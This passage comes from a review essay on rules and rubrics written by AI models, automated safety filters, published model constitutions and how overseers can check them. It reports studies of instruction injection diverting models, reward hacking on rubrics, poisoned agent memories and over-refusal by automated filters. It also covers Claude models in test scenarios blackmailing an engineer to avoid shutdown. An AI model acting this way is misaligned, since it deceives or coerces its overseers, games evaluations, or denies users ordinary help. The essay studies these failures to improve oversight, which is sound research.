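The quality of the rules therefore matters more when a student follows instructions well, because it gets more of the benefit from good rules and more of the harm from bad ones. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), stray instructions inside a document diverted the smallest Qwen3 model from its task 26% of the time and a much larger one 95% of the time. But age and size don't fully explain which models follow bad instructions. Of 18 models in *Pander Score* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to go along with a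 doubtful claim in an instruction, so its resistance to the lender's rules may be specific to that model.

A developer also cannot rely on the student to reject a rule it has reason to doubt. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models faulty programs with a wrong diagnosis of the fault. The models usually recognised that the diagnosis was wrong when asked, but tended to follow it anyway when told to repair the program. The three open models did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none. The models had little or no time to reason first.

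Wrong advice can mislead a model even when it is phrased as a suggestion. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong advice to tasks, using phrases such as "I think the issue is in...". On a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. A general warning about misleading suggestions helped only partly.

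### Criteria that models write for themselves

Few experiments have tested teacher-written rules on tasks without checkable answers. The closest evidence comes from rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score answers. Like rules, these criteria briefly state what a good answer should do, and models now write many of them.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. Seven judges picked the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, chosen so that the worse answer often looked more impressive. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with one it wrote itself and 82.5% with one written by people. All seven judges scored at least 22 points higher with the human rubrics than with their own. People had also decided which answers were better, which gives the human rubrics an advantage, but some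 of the models' criteria were plainly bad. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The model's rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate.

Training on such criteria can make the problem worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with criteria from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection generated by several models. Three strong judges then compared the model's answers before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including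 something, and very little was for avoiding errors.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split with another model trained on the same collection. Its score on a detailed medical checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. This happened partly because points were added up in a way that let a model make up for missing the crucial advice by adding easy extras. Requiring groups of the same criteria to be met together recovered a third of the loss. However, training on model-written criteria did improve writing and dialogue.

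A teacher that writes rules and then checks whether the student followed them can miss a decline in quality. The student can follow every rule while its answers get worse in ways that no rule mentions. Training a student for a score carries the same risk, though a rule in a prompt puts less pressure on the student than thousands of rounds of such training.

### Using such rules anyway

The main argument for using the rules is that without them, the student relies on its own judgement, which nobody has confirmed either. In the RubricBench comparison, all seven judges did better with their own criteria than with none, although for five of them the gain was less than five points. A lender that waited for proof of every rule would have to screen applicants without guidance in the meantime.

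People can also write the criteria and leave only the scoring to models. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one human grader with a model and found that, for 91 of 103 criteria, agreement within the group did not fall. It still recommends checking the model against human graders for each task and criterion before relying on it.

Pawelek advises comparing rankings with real decisions or outcomes wherever any exist, and testing both versions of the instructions on the same applicants. The winning version then needs a test on new applicants. The best of three versions for Sonnet 5 beat the existing system's AUC by 0.127 on the 50 applicants used to choose it, but by only 0.027 on 100 new ones. Pawelek also suggests searching the instructions for statistics rewritten as unconditional rules, which a person can do without outcome data.

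When models must judge, Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of models from different companies. Pombal and colleagues found that such a panel reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it, and its members may still all be wrong about the same thing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds a check during training. Every 20 steps, the usual judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the student's answers to tasks unlike the training ones. If the usual judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's fall, the student is probably learning to score well with the usual judge without giving better answers.

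A developer can also keep an unconfirmed rule in the prompt, where it is easy to withdraw, instead of training the student to match a copy of itself that was given the rule. Experiments can supply some of the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants whom a rule would reject and see how many repay. Some of those loans would fail, but the lender would find out whether the rule was right. Courts and hospitals can seldom run that kind of test, because a mistake would harm the people involved.

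## Learned rules as limits on behaviour, and how they are overseen

A teacher can also write rules about what a student must not do, such as helping someone build a weapon or giving out a customer's address. Such a rule produces a fix when it makes the student decline a harmful request, and a regression when it makes the student decline a harmless one. A developer who tests only harmful requests will see the fixes but miss the regressions, so a student that refused everything would get a perfect score.

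### From harmful answers to new training data

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, automated the whole process, from provoking harmful answers to training on better ones. They began with red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo marked each of the student's answers as positive or negative. GPT-4 read the negative answers and their prompts, then proposed principles to prevent such answers. The student compared its answer with each principle in turn and revised it where necessary. Chen and colleagues trained the student on the revised answers and moved on to the next batch of prompts.

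The first principles GPT-4 wrote were broad, such as putting the safety of all living beings first. By round 78 with one student, it was writing rules about arithmetic, including "Double-check calculations to avoid errors." One published principle begins "The message is neutral as it is an internal thought", which isn't a rule. GPT-4 had apparently given a verdict on an answer, and the program stored it as a principle.

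The students were Llama-2, Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, each with 7 or 13 billion weights. In one test, they had to pick the better of two answers. After training with the largest set of prompts, Llama-2-7B picked the harmless answer 77.6% of the time, up from 62.1%, and Vicuna-7B rose from 79.3% to 93.1%. These gains amount to nine and eight questions, while Vicuna-13B gained one question.

Chen and colleagues also report that Llama-2-7B scored 81.4% overall, beating the 78.3% scored by the version that Meta had trained on more than a million human judgements. But the model's scores in the test's four categories work out at about 69% overall, not 81.4%. Its best overall score that does match its category scores is 73.8%, which is below 78.3%, so the claim that it beat Meta's version fails.

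The researchers did not measure whether the trained models refused harmless requests. The closest evidence is a set of 59 helpfulness questions, on which scores rose in some runs and fell in others. Llama-2-13B fell from 76.3% to 71.2% with one set of prompts, a loss of three questions. On these questions the model chooses between two ready-made answers, so the scores don't show how it would respond when a gardener asks how to kill weeds. Excessive refusal is a risk with this method because every training example starts from a prompt meant to provoke harm, and GPT-3.5-turbo would presumably accept a refusal. Yang and colleagues' model became less helpful on harmless questions after they trained it on a refusal rule.

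### Policies that take effect immediately

Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, keeps the limits outside the student's weights. Each request first goes through a filter. If the filter lets it through, the student answers, and GPT-4o checks the answer before the user sees it. If GPT-4o finds the answer harmful, the system blocks it, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a policy that goes straight into the filter. The policy, which the student never reads, is either a pattern of words to block or an embedding of the harmful request with a similarity threshold for blocking new requests.

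In each of five trials, the system started with no policies and received 520 harmful requests. It wrote about 240 policies per trial, and on average 0.27% of the requests resulted in the user receiving a harmful answer. Slater acknowledges that GPT-4o's check would keep this figure low by itself. The policies mainly save time, since the filter takes about 15 milliseconds and the check about a second.

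Slater also froze the 159 policies that the system had written from 260 harmful requests and tested them on new requests. They blocked 178 of 260 harmful requests (68.5%) and 6 of 260 harmless ones (2.3%). At these rates, if a service received 10,000 requests and 100 were harmful, the policies would block about 69 harmful requests and about 228 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests might be acceptable if nothing else protected the user, but GPT-4o's check would catch nearly all of the 69 anyway.

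Some mistakes are easy to predict from the policies. One harmful request was to teach children how to access and use firearms. The resulting pattern blocks any request in which "teach", "instruct" or "show" comes shortly before "children" or "kids", followed by "firearm", "gun" or "weapon". It would also block a parent's question about how to teach kids about gun safety.

An embedding policy is much harder to inspect than a word pattern, because a person can't tell which requests will fall within a similarity threshold of, say, 0.85. When Slater allowed only embedding policies, the filter blocked none of the 260 harmless requests, but it stopped only 36 harmful ones. Word patterns alone, which people can read, stopped 279 harmful requests but also blocked 5% of the harmless ones.

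People can switch off any policy from a dashboard, but only after it has taken effect. The program checks a new policy's format but does not try it on harmless requests first. Slater warns that an attacker could deliberately provoke the system into writing policies so broad that they block ordinary users, but did not test for this.

Google has people review model-written guidelines before use. In the automated red teaming described in its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini writes some of the guidelines and human experts write others. Some copies of Gemini use them to provoke bad answers from the model under test, and other copies use them to judge the answers. The failures then go into new tests and training data, so a guideline can affect the trained model without appearing in its prompt.

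Google counts unhelpful answers as failures too. In these tests, the dangerous-content violation rate fell from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the helpfulness violation rate fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. These figures reflect every change to the models, so they don't show what the guidelines contributed. Google also doesn't explain how the reviewers worked or how many guidelines they rejected.

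Reviewers may also fail to notice what a model has left out. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models from six families wrote constitutions for AI agents, and each family emphasised different subjects. The models included human accountability only when instructed to. A reviewer who saw only one draft could approve every clause without noticing that human accountability was missing.

### What people can do with a readable rule

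The argument for written limits is that people can inspect, edit, trace and withdraw them, unlike habits stored in a model's weights. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) make this case for robots in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used AI to turn ordinary photographs into risky scenes, for example by adding a small child next to a robot, and had Gemini write rules to prevent harm in those scenes. Other rules came from hospital injury reports.

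The rules stay in the prompt. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini identifies the instruction as a violation, cites the numbered rule about fire hazards and suggests turning the stove off first. If the verdict were wrong, a person would know which rule to examine. Automatic amendments raised one rule set's agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated set reached 84.3%, higher than any set written by people.

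Knowing why a rule exists also helps people decide whether to keep it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes instructions for labelling harmful conversations, in which every rule settles a boundary case that would otherwise remain unresolved. The instructions for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines. If those cases are recorded, someone who wants to delete a line can check which case it settles.

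*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, also lists up-front transparency as a benefit of clear rules. It weighs this against the benefits of cultivating a model's judgement.

### When an explanation becomes an unsafe rule

People can approve a text that looks sensible but later leads a model to give bad advice. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories contained misleading accounts of past events. One memory attributes an older adult's injury-free exercise to a youthful mindset. An agent may repeat this as general advice and overlook the next person's physical condition or medical history. In another case, a user who has often given their address to delivery services asks whether to give it to a stranger who is buying their laptop. The agent generalises from the deliveries and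 says yes.

The benchmark has 108 question-answering cases, in areas such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 cases in which the agent uses tools such as email. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the memories, mixing correct and misleading ones, and people reviewed them. In each case, the agent handled three related requests, and the program added each response to the agent's memory. Some runs included a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was unsafe.

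These are the percentages of unsafe answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to the questions:

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.3 | 32.3 | 21.2 |
| Memory | 67.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Memory and biased feedback | 66.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| The same, with safety instructions | 42.0 | 49.0 | 66.0 |
| The same, with tools to check and correct memories | 19.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 |

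The memories made Gemini's answers much less safe, and each round of biased feedback made them worse. Letting the agent correct its memories helped more than giving it safety instructions, but in that condition it could also search the web. GPT-5's unsafe answers followed a similar pattern, rising from 49% to 78% over three rounds of biased feedback.

The memories mattered much less in the tasks with tools. In the first round, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of those tasks without memories and 77.1% with them. The researchers also deliberately made the memories misleading, so the results don't show how often an agent's own explanations would cause such harm. The results do suggest that an overseer should read the agent's answers as well as its memories, because an account of one event can look harmless until the agent applies it to another.

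### The text and the trained model

Conflicts between rules also make it hard to predict a model's behaviour from the text. Razmara and colleagues' models followed far fewer rules when given two files instead of one, so approving each file separately would not have revealed the problem. When a model is trained on the rules, the text describes what the developer wanted, which may differ from what the model learned.

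AI companies now publish specifications of how their models should behave, which lets outsiders measure this gap. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from these specifications and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. More recent models seem to do better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't tell whether training on the specifications caused the improvement, since general training may have improved too, and the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

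Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found much higher violation rates for GPT models when they looked only at hard constraints, which they identified by wording such as "must". GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of Anthropic's in 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them in 3 of 87. However, the two companies' documents are not equally demanding, and both Claude models broke OpenAI's hard constraints about 19% of the time. GPT-4o is also 16 months older than the version of OpenAI's Model Spec used in the tests. On a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.5, which is newer than that version, still failed 32%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

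The exact rates are uncertain. In a sample of the tests, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on which model judged the answers, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Some rules also lost their qualifications when a program extracted them from the documents, which inflates the number of violations. Rhodes and Singer left out requests that a model declined to engage with, so a model could improve its score by refusing more. When they counted every such request as a violation, the Claude models' scores fell by only two to three points.

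*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to make trained behaviour carry over to new situations. In earlier tests, Claude models acting as agents in a fictional company had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, but its rate of misconduct in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

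They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, which told the model, for example, to be open about its reasoning and leave important decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, much as Ibrahim and colleagues had done with hints, and misconduct fell to about 3%. In these examples, the model more often explained why the misconduct would be wrong instead of just ignoring the opportunity.

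Training a model on scenarios very close to the test can mislead an overseer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

Training on conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma generalised better than training on scenarios resembling the test. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of the scenarios, and gave better results in a broader audit. Claude had rewritten each answer in the conversations with the relevant part of its constitution in the prompt. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

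A model could also learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that remembered the text better tended to do better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a difference that remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations. Anthropic (2026) has since run simulations on its own and other companies' models to look for more kinds of misconduct.

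The constitution is a long document that gives reasons, so these results may not apply to short rules drawn from failures. The results still suggest that a teacher should explain the reason for a limit, and that developers should test that limit in situations unlike the one that prompted it.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a more direct way to make text and behaviour agree. The model states how it handles a type of request, then answers such requests, and training rewards it when judges find that its answers match its statement. A model could also earn this reward by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so, and the researchers had to add ordinary instruction training to prevent this.

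### Records an overseer needs

To judge a learned limit, an overseer would need to see the failures behind it, the conditions in which it applies, and results on both harmful and harmless requests. If the developer has trained the limit into the model, the overseer also needs to know how the model behaves without the text in its prompt, and how to undo the training. All three systems in which models write the limits come with results on harmful requests, but they differ on the rest:

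| Record | IterAlign | Slater's system | Google's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure behind each rule | Sample rules, without the answers that prompted them | Shown for some sample policies | Not published |
| Conditions of use | Mostly missing from the sample rules | Exact pattern or similarity threshold | Not published |
| Results on harmless requests | 59 multiple-choice questions | 260 requests per trial | Rate of unhelpful answers |
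| Behaviour without the rule text | Tested after training | Student never reads the policies | Tests of the trained model |
| Way to undo | Not described | A switch for each policy | Not described |

Slater's system provides the most complete records, which is easier for a filter than for a trained model. Even so, an overseer can learn little about any one policy from an average false-alarm rate. The parent's question about gun safety would test the firearms pattern better than 260 unrelated requests. A developer could ask the teacher to write a few harmless requests that resemble each failure and have people check them before the limit takes effect.

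Someone other than the developer should also hold some of the tests, since Kutasov and colleagues showed how training can improve a test score without fixing the wider problem. Google has a separate group run its final safety tests before release. The group shares its general findings with the development team, but not the test prompts.

Undoing a trained limit is the hardest requirement to meet. A developer can restore a saved version of the student, but that also removes everything the student has learned since. To withdraw one rule, the developer could retrain the saved version without the examples that came from that rule, if someone had recorded which examples those were. With IterAlign, even this would not produce the model that would have existed without the rule, because each round of training changed which harmful answers the student gave next, and therefore which rules GPT-4 wrote.
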